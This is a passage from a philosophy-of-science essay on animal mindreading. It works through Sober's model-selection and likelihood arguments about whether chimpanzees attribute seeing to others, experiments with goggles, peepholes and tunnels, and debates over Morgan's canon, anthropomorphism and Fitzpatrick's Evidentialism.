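One can easily invent a lower explanation for each of these results. Perhaps subordinates learn to prefer food behind barriers, and separately learn that food is safe if the dominant was away when it was put down. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that a collection of such rules seems ad hoc. But in 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes had asked why unifying the results should count in an explanation's favour. Under AIC, it counts because a unified model uses the same parameters for several sets of data, so it has fewer of them and is less likely to overfit.

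Sober compares two models of how likely a subordinate is to take a piece of food. The model he calls Second is second-order, because it gives the subordinate beliefs about what the dominant saw. It has two parameters:

P(takes the food | believes the dominant did not see it) = p

P(takes the food | believes the dominant saw it) = q

First is a first-order model. It gives the subordinate beliefs only about barriers and about who was present, and it needs a pair of parameters for each kind of situation:

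| The subordinate believes that | Probability of taking the food if so | Probability if not |
|---|---|---|
| an opaque barrier is between the dominant and the food | p₁ | q₁ |
| a transparent barrier is between them | p₂ | q₂ |
| the dominant was absent when the food was put down | p₃ | q₃ |

First will fit any data from these situations at least as well as Second, because setting p₁ and p₃ equal to p, and the other four parameters equal to q, makes it identical to Second. First can also fit some data better. If subordinates take 72 per cent of the pieces behind opaque barriers and 66 per cent of those put down in the dominant's absence, First can match both figures, while Second has only one parameter for both situations.

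Sober leaves open which model would do better on the actual data. Suppose the log-likelihood is −212 for the best-fitting version of Second and −210 for the best-fitting version of First.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −212 | 2 | −214 |
| First | −210 | 6 | −216 |

Second wins by two points, although it fits the data worse. First has four more parameters, so to get the better score it would have to improve the log-likelihood by more than 4, which means its best-fitting version would have to make the data more than e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as Second's does. It makes them only e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The law of likelihood still favours the fitted version of First over the fitted version of Second by that factor. AIC is meant instead to estimate which model will do better on new trials after being fitted to the old ones.

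The threshold rises with the number of kinds of situation. If experimenters tested ten kinds and First needed a separate pair of parameters for each, First would have 20 parameters and Second would have 2, so First would have to fit better by more than 18.

Second would fit less well if subordinates treated the situations differently. Suppose they took the hidden food in 50 of 100 trials with an opaque barrier and in 70 of 100 trials where the dominant had missed the hiding. Second would have to use 60 per cent for both, which would lower its log-likelihood by about 4.2 compared with First. That alone would give First the better score. The failed replication therefore bears on the choice between the models. If chimpanzees respond to what a dominant witnessed but not to opaque barriers, a single belief about seeing is a poor summary of their behaviour, and First's extra parameters are worth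 including.

### A winning model need not be true

Sober accepts that AIC does not estimate the probability that a model is true. Scientists often test models that everyone knows to be false, and under this criterion such a model can be expected to predict better than a true one. Suppose that subordinates follow three separate rules, but the rules lead them to take hidden food at nearly the same rate. Second would then be a false account of their minds. With few trials, it could still predict better than First, because it would estimate one rate from all the trials instead of several rates from a few trials each.

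If the experimenters ran three times as many trials and observed exactly the same frequencies, both log-likelihoods would triple but the penalties would stay the same. Second would score −636 − 2 = −638 and First would score −630 − 6 = −636, so First would win even though the chimpanzees' minds had not changed. This reversal makes sense if the question is which model to use for prediction, since the larger data set allows more reliable estimates of First's six parameters. Second's original win therefore did not establish that chimpanzees have beliefs about seeing.

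Researchers also have to decide whether they want to predict the behavior of a group or of its individual members. Sober discusses a 2006 study by Jensen and colleagues of whether chimpanzees care if others get food. The pooled results suggested that they don't, though two of the six chimpanzees showed possible signs of altruism. Sober sees no contradiction in using one model to predict the group and different models to predict its members. Likewise, the model that best predicts how often the nine subordinates in Hare and colleagues' study take hidden food as a group may not be the best model of any one of them. Hare and colleagues also tested the same few animals repeatedly, so it would be a mistake to calculate a log-likelihood as if there had been 528 independent choices.

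Sober does think AIC has some connection with the truth, because it also estimates how close the fitted model, with its parameters filled in, comes to the true probabilities. He therefore recommends being an instrumentalist about models, treating them as tools for prediction, but a realist about fitted models. In Second's case, though, these are the probabilities of taking food, and a fitted model could get them right while being wrong about which beliefs produce the behavior.

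### Beliefs that nobody can observe

In the cancer example, researchers can count the smokers. Nobody can count the trials on which a chimpanzee believed that a dominant had seen the food. The data give the frequency of an action A in a physical situation S, while the models' parameters are probabilities of A given a belief B. If the situation affects the action only through the belief, the two are related as follows:

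P(A | S) = P(A | B) × P(B | S) + P(A | not B) × P(not B | S)

Sober assumes that P(B | S) = 1, meaning that the physical situation, together with the chimpanzee's other mental states, determines what she believes. The second term then disappears, leaving P(A | S) = P(A | B), and the observed frequency is an estimate of the parameter. He says he doesn't see how else to estimate the parameters.

The assumption is strong. Suppose that subordinates take the food in 68 per cent of the trials in which the dominant could not have seen it. Perhaps they always realise that the dominant couldn't see it, and take the food 68 per cent of the time. Or perhaps they realise it on 80 per cent of trials, take the food 80 per cent of the time when they do, and take it 20 per cent of the time when they don't. That also gives 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The observed frequency can't distinguish a reliable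 but cautious mindreader from a bolder one who is sometimes inattentive. First needs the same assumption about beliefs in barriers, so the assumption doesn't obviously favour either model, but the scores are for simplified versions of both.

The assumption also helps Sober answer an objection. A chimpanzee who believes that the dominant can't see the food presumably also believes that there is a barrier in the way. Someone might object that the second-order model therefore needs parameters for both kinds of belief, and so could never be the simpler one. Sober replies that a model need not have parameters for everything its subject requires. An animal with a psychology must get energy from its environment, but psychologists can leave its metabolism out of their models. If the barrier always produces the belief about the barrier, and this always produces the belief about seeing, then neither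 step needs a parameter, and only p and q remain. But if a chimpanzee could notice the barrier without drawing any conclusion about what the dominant sees, a realistic model would need a parameter for how often she draws that conclusion. The result that mindreading requires no extra parameters therefore depends on treating that step as certain.

### A first-order rival with two parameters

Sober says that he has no stake in First being the best first-order model, and Andrews explains why this matters. Behaviour-readers need not learn separately about barriers, turned backs and absent rivals if they can group all of these under one concept. Robert Lurz has suggested direct line of gaze, which is a relation between an animal's eyes and an object. Barriers, distance and position determine it, and a chimpanzee could keep track of it without having any idea that others have minds. The rival model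 would then be

P(takes the food | believes the dominant had no line of gaze to it) = p

P(takes the food | believes the dominant had a line of gaze to it) = q

This model has two parameters, like Second, and sorts the situations the same way. A transparent barrier leaves the line of gaze open and an opaque one blocks it. A dominant who was away when the food was put down had no line of gaze to it then. With the invented data, the new model would have a log-likelihood of −212 and a score of −214, the same as Second, so AIC would rank them equally.

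The behaviour-reading hypothesis requires only that chimpanzees "lack mental concepts altogether", in Lurz's words, quoted by the Brains Blog, so it does not require First's six parameters. It covers a chimpanzee with dozens of narrow rules as well as one with a single broad rule about lines of gaze. The number of parameters can be a reason to reject the narrow rules, and Sober's argument is a good one against a defender of the lower explanation who invents a new rule for every experiment, but it does not work against someone who starts with the broad rule.

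However, if the chimpanzees must have learned the broad rule, such a person should explain how the animals came to group transparent barriers with open space and opaque barriers with absence. The origin of mindreading needs explaining too. AIC doesn't address either origin, because it compares models by how well they predict these choices, not by how an animal could have acquired the concepts involved.

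### The chimpanzee as the one making predictions

Clatterbuck (2015), in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, argues that Sober's approach fails to answer the logical problem, the objection that a mindreader must also read behaviour, so that reading behaviour alone could explain whatever mindreading explains. She proposes applying model selection to chimpanzees' own models of how others behave. First and Second are scientists' models, and a two-parameter model might predict a chimpanzee best even if the chimpanzee relies on a long list of rules. But chimpanzees also have to predict others from limited experience, so their own models can overfit too.

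Suppose a young subordinate chimpanzee has met dominants in three kinds of situation where they couldn't see some food, four times in each. In all three, dominants leave such food alone 80 per cent of the time. If she learns a separate rule for each situation, she has to estimate each rate from four encounters, and her estimates will typically be wrong by about 20 percentage points. If she treats all three as cases of not seeing, she can estimate a single rate from twelve encounters, with a typical error of about 12 points. She can also apply that rate to a new kind of obstacle, provided she recognises that it blocks the dominant's view, whereas with separate rules she would have to learn a new rate from scratch.

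Clatterbuck concludes that mindreading models have an adaptive advantage. If so, mindreading is an example of the faster learning that counted against Morgan's argument from natural selection.

How much pooling helps depends on the circumstances. If dominants left food alone 95 per cent of the time in one situation and 50 per cent in another, pooling the encounters would mislead the subordinate about both. An old chimpanzee with hundreds of encounters in each situation would gain little from pooling, for the same reason that First overtook Second when the number of trials tripled. A subordinate who grouped the situations by line of gaze would have the same twelve encounters to learn from as the mindreader, so she would learn as fast and be as well prepared for a new barrier. The mindreader's advantage therefore comes from grouping the situations, whether or not she thinks of them as cases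 of seeing.

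## Can behaviour alone separate mindreading from behaviour-reading?

A chimpanzee that only tracked lines of gaze would choose the same food as one that understood seeing, at least in the contests that Hare and colleagues staged. The psychologists Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn think this difficulty affects almost every experiment on animal mindreading. Their argument, the logical problem that Clatterbuck set out to answer, is that a mindreader must also read behaviour, because nobody perceives another's mental states directly. A chimpanzee can conclude that a dominant has seen some food only from something observable, such as the dominant facing the food while someone puts it down. If the chimpanzee also knows what dominants who have faced food tend to do next, it can predict the dominant's behaviour without thinking about seeing.

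In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) expect even a chimpanzee that reads only behaviour to group pursed lips and bristling hair under one concept of threat display, and to know that a charge may follow. They apply the same idea to the experiment in which a new dominant replaced the one who had watched the food being hidden. A mindreading subordinate may think that Joe, the first dominant, saw the food and so knows where it is, whereas Mary, the replacement, did not see it. A behaviour-reading subordinate may think that Joe was present and facing the food, so he will probably go after it, whereas Mary was absent and probably won't.

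More controls don't help separate mindreading from behaviour-reading, because experimenters can only vary what the dominant chimpanzee sees by varying something the subordinate can observe. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, adds that unfamiliar props don't help either. A chimpanzee that has learned to crack pecans has some idea what to do with a walnut, and one that has never seen a Plexiglas barrier may still treat it like other things it can see through.

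This seems to mean that the law of likelihood can't favour either mindreading or behaviour-reading. Let M be the hypothesis that the subordinate uses what it observes to form a belief about what the dominant saw, then uses that belief to predict what the dominant will do. Let B be the hypothesis that it makes the prediction directly from what it observes. If the extra belief never changes the prediction, the subordinate takes the food equally often under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many trials are run. Sober agrees that the frequency of a response to a stimulus can't reveal how many links lie between them.

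But B does not stand for everything people call behaviour-reading. In Povinelli's earlier experiments with Timothy Eddy, for example, chimpanzees could beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. They immediately preferred someone facing them to someone with her back turned, but at first they begged as readily from a person with a blindfold over her eyes as from one with a blindfold over her mouth. Povinelli thought such failures fit a model in which chimpanzees reason about postures and faces, not about seeing.

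Suppose a mindreader would pass the blindfold test with a probability of 0.8 and a behaviour-reader with a probability of 0.5. A failure then favours behaviour-reading by a factor of 2.5 (0.5 / 0.2), and a pass would have favoured mindreading by a factor of 1.6 (0.8 / 0.5). Whatever the numbers, the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1, so a failure can favour behaviour-reading only if a pass would have favoured mindreading. Povinelli recalls that a philosopher in Boston suggested to him after a lecture that, on his own reasoning, even a pass would not have been evidence of a theory of mind, and that he "merely blinked" in response. He now applies the logical problem to his own tests too, but if a pass would not have been evidence for mindreading, the failures were not evidence for behaviour-reading either.

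A sceptic could respond to a pass by adding a rule about covered eyes to the behaviour-reader's repertoire. Behaviour-reading would then explain the result as well as mindreading does, but this would be a different hypothesis from the one that predicted failure. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that the experiments severely test mindreading but not the alternatives. On this view, an alternative explanation can weaken the evidence for mindreading by identifying a confound, some other factor that might have produced the result, but not merely by existing.

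### Sober's two-task test

Sober tries to break the tie by looking at two responses instead of one. He uses two tasks from *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others* (Melis, Call and Tomasello, 2006), in which a chimpanzee competed with a human for food. The human sat in a booth with a piece of food on either side and could pull both pieces out of reach. In the first task, the chimpanzee could approach unseen, but then had to reach through either a clear tunnel or an opaque one. In the second, both tunnels were clear and the human was looking away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when it opened.

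Melis and colleagues report that the chimpanzees preferred the opaque tunnel in the first task and the silent one in the second. Andrews describes both preferences as overwhelming. But *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) gives the average for the opaque tunnel as only 57 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Either preference alone could come from mindreading or from a learned rule. Sober asks whether the two are connected, using the idea of screening off. A barometer helps predict a storm, but not for someone who already knows the air pressure, because the pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm. Similarly, a stimulus S screens off two responses from each other if, given S, one response has no bearing on the probability of the other:

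P(R₁ and R₂ | S) = P(R₁ | S) × P(R₂ | S)

Suppose a chimpanzee can choose an opaque tunnel in one task and, straight afterwards, a silent one in another. Sober assumes that a behaviour-reader has learned two unrelated rules, one about opaque things and one about quiet things. Whether it applies one rule has no bearing on whether it applies the other, so the stimuli screen off the two choices from each other. A mindreader can make both choices because of the same thought, that the human might notice. If it has this thought in one task, it is more likely to have it in the next, so its choices should be correlated even when the stimuli stay the same.

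The size of the correlation follows from a simple model. Let i be the probability that the chimpanzee is thinking about being noticed during a given pair of trials. If it is, it conceals itself with probability a in each task, and if it isn't, with probability b. Suppose that its two choices are otherwise independent. Then

P(R₁ and R₂ | S) = i × a² + (1 − i) × b²

P(R₁ | S) = P(R₂ | S) = i × a + (1 − i) × b

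Under separate rules, the probability of concealment in both tasks is the square of the second quantity. Under mindreading it is higher by

i × (1 − i) × (a − b)²

For example, let i be 0.5, a be 0.9 and b be 0.5. The chimpanzee then conceals itself 70 per cent of the time in each task. A behaviour-reader with two separate rules could conceal itself just as often, but the probability of each pair of choices would be different.

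| Outcome of a pair of trials | Probability on mindreading | Probability on separate rules | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals itself in both tasks | 0.53 | 0.49 | 1.08 for mindreading |
| Conceals itself in only one | 0.34 | 0.42 | 1.24 for separate rules |
| Conceals itself in neither | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1.44 for mindreading |

Two failures favour mindreading more strongly than two successes do, because an animal that isn't thinking about the human will tend to do badly in both tasks.

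The differences are small, so even if the chimpanzee were a mindreader of this kind, it would typically take about 120 pairs of trials to reach a likelihood ratio of 8, Royall's proposed benchmark for moderate evidence. If the chimpanzee concealed itself only 57 per cent of the time, with a and b unchanged, it would take about 470 pairs.

The formula also gives zero when i is 1, since a belief that never varies can't make two choices vary together. But Sober's argument from model selection assumed that the situation always produces the relevant belief, so his two arguments apply to different chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that has the belief about the human only some of the time can show the correlation, but the simple two-parameter model of mindreading leaves out that variation.

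A correlation could have other causes too. A chimpanzee might apply two unrelated rules well when it is alert in the morning and badly when it is drowsy after a meal. Pooling the results of quick and slow learners would also produce a correlation. Experimenters could check for such causes by adding a third task that demands attention but involves no competitor. If success in that task correlated with success in the other two as strongly as they correlated with each other, general alertness would be a good explanation.

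In *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*, Braeuer, Keckeisen and colleagues tested dogs that could steal forbidden food from a tunnel. The dogs concealed the sound of the theft but not the sight of it, as one might expect if they had a rule for noise and none for visibility. However, they couldn't see the human while they were stealing, so they may have understood seeing but been unable to work out what the human could see.

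### Andrews on detection

Sober's prediction assumes that a behaviour-reader's rules are separate. Andrews objects that a behaviour-reader could unite them under a concept of detection. To detect something is just to respond to its presence, as litmus paper responds to acid without having a mind. A chimpanzee might remember getting food when it hid behind a rock and when it suppressed its usual food call. It could group these as occasions when others did not detect it, and choose both the opaque tunnel and the silent one to avoid being detected again.

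In the model, i would then be the probability that the chimpanzee is thinking about detection. Every number in the table's mindreading column would stay the same, so we couldn't distinguish this animal from a mindreader however much data we had from the two tasks. Sober accepts that the two hypotheses would be indistinguishable if the behaviour-reader also connected the tasks, but he thinks a pure behaviour-reader "will lack the resources" to do so. Andrews answers that a mindreader has to learn from experience that seeing and hearing both lead to noticing, and a behaviour-reader in the same group has the same experience to learn from.

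Andrews is right that the correlation would be good evidence against two separate rules, but would leave open whether the concept uniting the tasks is a mental one. Some researchers would be satisfied with evidence of a uniting concept. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed in 1996 that an animal represents a mental state if it groups many different causes and effects under one internal code, and Penn and Povinelli accepted a similar standard in 2007. By that standard, a chimpanzee with Andrews's concept of detection counts as a mindreader, and the remaining disagreement is over what to call it.

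### Masks, lids and peepholes

The goggles test is meant to give the mindreader information that the behaviour-reader lacks. Cecilia Heyes proposed it in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk described a version with buckets. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and finds itself in the dark, then puts on a blue one and can still see. Later it sees two people wearing the buckets for the first time, one in red and one in blue. Povinelli and Vonk thought that if it begs from the person in blue, we could be highly confident that it represents that person as seeing. The colours must be arbitrary, and the chimpanzee must never have watched anyone else behave with the buckets on, so that it has no regularity in others' behaviour to rely on.

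Karg and colleagues report that Penn and Povinelli got negative results from a similar test using buckets with visors. In Karg and colleagues' own first experiment, 25 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary learned that a mask was either opaque or see-through at close range. A human then held up a mask and turned towards one of two toys. The chimpanzees looked at that toy in about 60 per cent of trials, whichever kind of mask they had experienced. Karg and colleagues suggest that gaze-following may be too automatic to reveal much about perspective-taking.

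Their second experiment was a contest over food in two boxes, one with an opaque lid and the other with a lid of black fly screen. While the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see a peanut through the screen but not through the opaque lid. Once the lids were closed, both looked opaque to the chimpanzee, but the human opposite could still see through the screen. The human pulled the food away if she saw the chimpanzee's hand in the box.

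The 18 chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time, over 24 trials each. They showed no such preference in a control where one lid was opaque, the other was transparent and the human left the room. They could keep food only from the opaque box, so they could have learned to prefer it during the test, but they chose it no more often in the second session than in the first.

The preference was small, given that the animals had scored at least 83 per cent by the end of training, when they could see which box the human was facing. A chimpanzee would also choose the safe box 56 per cent of the time if it knew which box was safe on 12 per cent of trials and guessed on the rest. Karg and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater demands of the test, in which the animals had to remember what each lid was like.

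They also gave the chimpanzees a choice between an opaque lid and a plainly transparent one. Six animals were above chance with both the transparent lid and the screen, four only with the transparent lid and four only with the screen. If success with one were independent of success with the other, we would expect 5.6 animals to be above chance with both, so there is little sign of a common cause. But the sample was small, and none of the six was significantly above chance.

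In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) removed the competitor from view. Ravens hide food more quickly when others are watching, and return less often to improve the hiding place. Each raven learned to look through a peephole into the next room, where it watched a human hide food that it could then retrieve. In the test, the raven hid its own food with the windows between the rooms covered and one peephole open. The next room was empty, but a loudspeaker played raven sounds.

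When a peephole was open, the nine ravens that took part hid their food more quickly, and returned less often to improve the hiding places, than when the peepholes were closed. They had never seen another raven use a peephole. The sounds alone cannot explain the difference, since they were recordings of birds in the closed-peephole condition. As a group, however, the ravens did not reliably hide food in the part of the room out of view from the open peephole.

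### Why sceptics were not persuaded

Karg and colleagues mention the psychologist Gergely Csibra's 1998 objection that a chimpanzee may not think of its own seeing as a mental state, but only register that nothing stands between its eyes and an object. It could then learn that the screen leaves a path open, and avoid the box for that reason. They reply that the chimpanzee would have to imagine the screen from the human's side, since the closed lid looked opaque from its own. Csibra's explanation therefore requires more of the chimpanzee, but the animal could still pass the test without thinking of seeing as a mental state.

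Andrews has a different objection. A chimpanzee that finds it can't do things while wearing an opaque bucket might expect the same of anyone else wearing it. It might therefore beg from a person who isn't wearing it, without having any idea that the one who is can't see. Penn and Povinelli answer that the chimpanzee would still have to realise that the bucket causes a general inability to tell what is going on. Andrews replies that the chimpanzee could understand this inability as a lack of information without thinking of it as mental.

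The ravens' behaviour could have a similar explanation. Each bird had used a peephole to find food that someone else had hidden, so it might have learned that food in view of an open hole is at risk. Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, think the study raises the question of whether animals simulate other minds instead of theorising about them. A bird that simulates would use its own experience to model the other's, without needing a theory of what seeing is.

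Even on most of these objections, the animal applies its own experience of a barrier to another individual in a new situation, which is far more than reacting to a turned head. Some sceptics accept that these experiments show a new degree of flexibility but deny that they solve the logical problem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Animal Social Cognition*, 2024).

Animals can also fail the test. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, adapted both of Karg's tasks for pet dogs, using an opaque and a transparent screen inside coloured tunnels. The dogs remembered which tunnel they could see through. But they did not follow a human's gaze more often when she looked through the transparent screen, or prefer to steal where the opaque one blocked her view. Dogs are good at reading human behaviour in other experiments, so this skill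 alone does not seem to be enough to pass.

Lonardo and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study of great apes by Kano and colleagues. One group learned that a barrier was see-through at close range, and the other learned that it was opaque. Both groups then watched the same video, in which a human went behind the barrier while someone else moved an object. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque were more likely to look in anticipation towards the place where the human would wrongly expect the object to be. The human's behaviour can't explain this difference, because it was identical for both groups.

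Researchers still disagree about tests of this kind. Lonardo and colleagues consider them the best available, while Povinelli thinks no experiment in the current style can succeed. According to *Vicarious representation*, a 2020 paper on social cognition, the only consensus seems to be that chimpanzees have a theory of mind on some interpretations of the term and lack one on others.

### Specifying the rivals in advance

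Behaviour-reading is a composite hypothesis, and Andrews complains that both it and mindreading are catchalls. Suppose that one version of behaviour-reading involves a general concept, such as detection, and makes the same predictions as mindreading. Give it a weight of w, and give the remaining weight, 1 − w, to separate rules. If the data favour mindreading over separate rules by a factor of r, they favour it over behaviour-reading as a whole by

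r / (w × r + 1 − w)

As r grows, this ratio approaches 1/w but never reaches it.

| Weight of the general version (w) | Ratio for mindreading when r = 8 | When r = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 91 | 100 |

So if the general version has half the weight, an experiment can favour mindreading by no more than a factor of 2, however large it is. If the general version has only a hundredth of the weight, the experiment can be strong evidence for mindreading. A sceptic who decides after each result that behaviour-reading would have predicted it is in effect setting w to 1, so the ratio is always 1.

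The weight has to come from evidence other than the result in dispute. Tomasello and Call point out that there is rarely concrete evidence that the animals had the experiences they would need to learn a proposed rule. Researchers could look for such evidence before the test, or raise animals without those experiences. The number of rules also matters. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers counted at least nine that Penn and Povinelli needed by 2007 to cover the chimpanzee experiments. Whenever a rule was added after a result, behaviour-reading had failed to predict that result.

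Advocates of mindreading also have to commit themselves to a specific prediction. In the contest with the fly screen, the animals picked the opaque box in 56 per cent of 432 choices, or about 242. If we treat the choices as independent, which overstates the evidence, this result favours a mindreader who picks the opaque box 56 per cent of the time over an animal that guesses, by a factor of about 23. But it overwhelmingly favours the guessing animal over a mindreader who picks the opaque box 80 per cent of the time. Anyone who had predicted 80 per cent from the animals' training scores would have had to count the experiment as evidence against that hypothesis.

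## Does the risk of anthropomorphism justify a bias, or is Evidentialism enough?

Some defenders of Morgan's canon argue, without relying on simplicity, that people tend to credit animals with minds too much like their own, and that favouring lower explanations corrects for this. The entry on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this as a second interpretation of the rule, after parsimony. On this interpretation, researchers must show that basic mechanisms cannot explain a behaviour before they attribute a more human-like trait to the animal.

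There is good evidence that people over-attribute minds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three flat shapes moving around. Almost all the viewers described the shapes in human terms, for example as fighting or chasing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites later studies in which people quickly attributed mental states in response to cues such as eyes. Dacey, who treats claims about parsimony as local claims about evidence, suggests that this habit is a mental short cut for anticipating what other agents will do. It produces false positives when something without the relevant mental state triggers it.

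Thomas doubts that Morgan could have meant the canon as a safeguard against anthropomorphism. Morgan's method was to introspect and then reason by analogy to the animal, so it already involved some anthropomorphism. This objection weakens the interpretation of Morgan more than the case for using the canon as a safeguard, because people who have to reason from their own minds may need a safeguard most.

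### Correcting for a bias

A correction for over-attribution should match the size of the error. Suppose an experiment favours neither explanation, so its likelihood ratio is 1, but an observer who is fond of animals sees it as favouring the higher explanation by a factor of 4. Dividing by 4 brings the observer back to 1, which is a tie. Under the Conservative Canon, one accepts the lowest explanation that fits the data, so the observer would accept the lower explanation despite the tie. Fitzpatrick calls this "overkill", since the observer could stay neutral.

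The correction also has to match the observer's bias. Suppose a record of slow learning favours trial and error over insight by a factor of 6. The fond observer sees a factor of only 1.5, and multiplying by 4 corrects this to 6. A sceptic with an equally strong bias in the other direction sees a factor of 24. Multiplying that by 4 would give 96, which is 16 times too high.

De Waal, Sober, and Andrews and Huss all point out that researchers can make two mistakes: crediting an animal with a capacity it lacks, and denying it a capacity it has. De Waal calls the second mistake anthropodenial, and Andrews and Huss call it anthropectomy. A rule that always favours the lower explanation makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often researchers make each mistake. We can't learn this from the film of moving shapes, because its viewers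 were not trained to study animals.

Fitzpatrick thinks the training has sometimes produced the opposite bias. For part of the twentieth century, psychologists widely assumed that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. Since this claim had little direct support, he attributes its acceptance to a fear of anthropomorphism.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes another source of under-attribution, which he calls anthropofabulation. People judge animals against an inflated sense of their own cognitive abilities. Shettleworth also notes that research keeps finding simple, unconscious and sometimes irrational processes behind human behaviour. She draws a sceptical lesson about animals from this, while Buckner concludes that the usual comparison is unfair to them. Both could be right. Tony lacks insight into latches, but if most people open gates by habit, this sets him apart from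 them less than it seems to.

Researchers have preferences about their results too. Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton surveyed 210 animal cognition researchers for *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (2021). In 39.7 per cent of responses, researchers said they sometimes hoped for one result over another, and in 38.8 per cent they said they often did. Yet 84 per cent said they could often or always set their biases aside and run a fair test. Respondents were more worried about bias in the field as a whole than in their own work. These answers are a good reason for safeguards, but they don't show that most researchers favour higher explanations.

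Dacey recommends methods known to reduce implicit bias, such as making counter-stereotypical information salient. For example, a researcher might imagine insects behaving intelligently, since people rarely anthropomorphise insects. This would presumably weaken the link between seeming familiar and seeming intelligent. Unlike the canon, these methods target the bias itself and do not prescribe what to conclude from the data.

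### Is "no higher cognition" a null hypothesis?

The reasons for privileging a null hypothesis in statistics don't carry over to claims about an animal's mind. Researchers can express the burden of proof in statistical terms by calling the claim that an animal lacks some higher capacity the null hypothesis. This label favors the lower explanation, because researchers must reject a null hypothesis before they can report an effect.

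The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the statistical case with crows that drop nuts onto roads and collect them once they crack. An experimenter wants to know whether approaching cars affect how often the crows drop nuts. The time of day, the season and the distance to the nearest nut trees may also affect this. The statistical null hypothesis is that these extraneous variables account for any difference between trials with and without cars. The researcher uses the experiment to estimate how much the results vary for such reasons, and uses a test statistic to judge whether the observed difference is larger than that variation would produce.

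"Crows don't understand that cars crack nuts", by contrast, is a composite hypothesis, like "some associative process". It covers crows that associate the sound of engines with food, which would respond to cars, and crows that inherited a habit of dropping nuts from a height, which would not. The hypothesis therefore doesn't determine how the results should vary, so there is no test statistic for it.

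Rejecting the statistical null hypothesis also doesn't settle whether chimpanzees read minds or only behaviour. In Hare and colleagues' contests over hidden fruit, eight of nine subordinate chimpanzees did better when the dominant had not seen where the fruit was. That result is hard to attribute to chance, so what the dominant saw probably made a difference, but mindreading and behaviour-reading both predict that it would.

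Another mistake is to treat a failure to reject the null hypothesis as a finding that the animal lacks the capacity. Suppose an animal with some capacity picks the right one of two boxes 60 per cent of the time, and an animal without it guesses. Over 24 trials, an animal that guesses has about a 3 per cent chance of picking the right box at least 17 times. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, 17 is the lowest passing score. The table shows the consequences.

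| Result | Probability with the capacity | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or more correct | 0.19 | 0.03 | 6 for the capacity |
| 16 or fewer correct | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.2 for its absence |

Even an animal with the capacity would usually fail this test, so a failure is very weak evidence that the animal lacks it. A researcher who treated absence as the null hypothesis and kept it after a failure would be relying almost entirely on that starting assumption.

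Andrews and Huss conclude that "the onus is on the skeptic" to explain why the sceptical hypothesis is the proper null. The sceptic might have a good explanation, such as that one hypothesis has independent support that the other lacks, or predicts new results better. These reasons are open to debate, but calling a hypothesis the "null" makes it seem that statistics has already settled the matter.

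### Fitzpatrick's rule

Fitzpatrick proposes a rule called Evidentialism in place of the canon. Suppose two cognitive processes, X and Y, could each explain an animal's behaviour. We should not endorse the explanation by X on the basis of the available evidence when that evidence "gives us no reason to prefer it" to the explanation by Y. The rule applies whether Y is higher or lower than X on the psychological scale.

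The table below compares this rule with the Conservative Canon and the Restraining Canon, which both forbid accepting the higher explanation while a lower one is available. In each row, the lower explanation is compatible with the data.

| What the evidence favours | Conservative Canon | Restraining Canon | Evidentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The higher explanation | Accept the lower | Withhold the higher | One may endorse the higher |
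| Neither | Accept the lower | Withhold the higher | Endorse neither |
| The lower explanation | Accept the lower | Withhold the higher | One may endorse the lower |

The rules agree about the last row, where the evidence settles which explanation to endorse. The Restraining Canon is hardest to apply to the first row, because the result there depends on what makes a lower explanation "available". If an explanation is available whenever someone can construct it, the Restraining Canon forbids endorsing the higher explanation in all three rows. If it is available only when the evidence supports it at least as well as the higher one, the Restraining Canon permits the higher explanation in the first row. It then sets the same requirement for higher explanations as Evidentialism does, but sets none for lower ones.

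Fitzpatrick counts as evidence any information that bears on how well supported a psychological hypothesis is. This can include the animal's behaviour, the complexity of its nervous system, its way of life and the abilities of its relatives. His rule therefore compares explanations by something closer to their posterior odds than to their likelihoods alone. In the earlier example, a monkey and a fly both passed a test of metacognition, but metacognition was assumed to be much more common among the monkey's relatives. Because of that difference, Evidentialism allows a researcher to conclude that the monkey has metacognition and the fly does not.

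Being able to think of a lower explanation is not evidence for it. Fitzpatrick calls it "armchair denialism" to treat this as a reason to accept the lower explanation, and he gives Carruthers's conclusion that animals lack metacognition as an example. A newly proposed explanation does matter, because the researcher must now compare the favoured explanation with it, but the new one may do badly in that comparison.

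Useful evidence often comes from how an animal fails. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend "signature testing", in which researchers examine an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes. Morgan did something like this when he threw the ball against a different surface, and Tony searched the old place for eleven minutes. Very few explanations fitted that mistake, though several would have fitted a successful catch.

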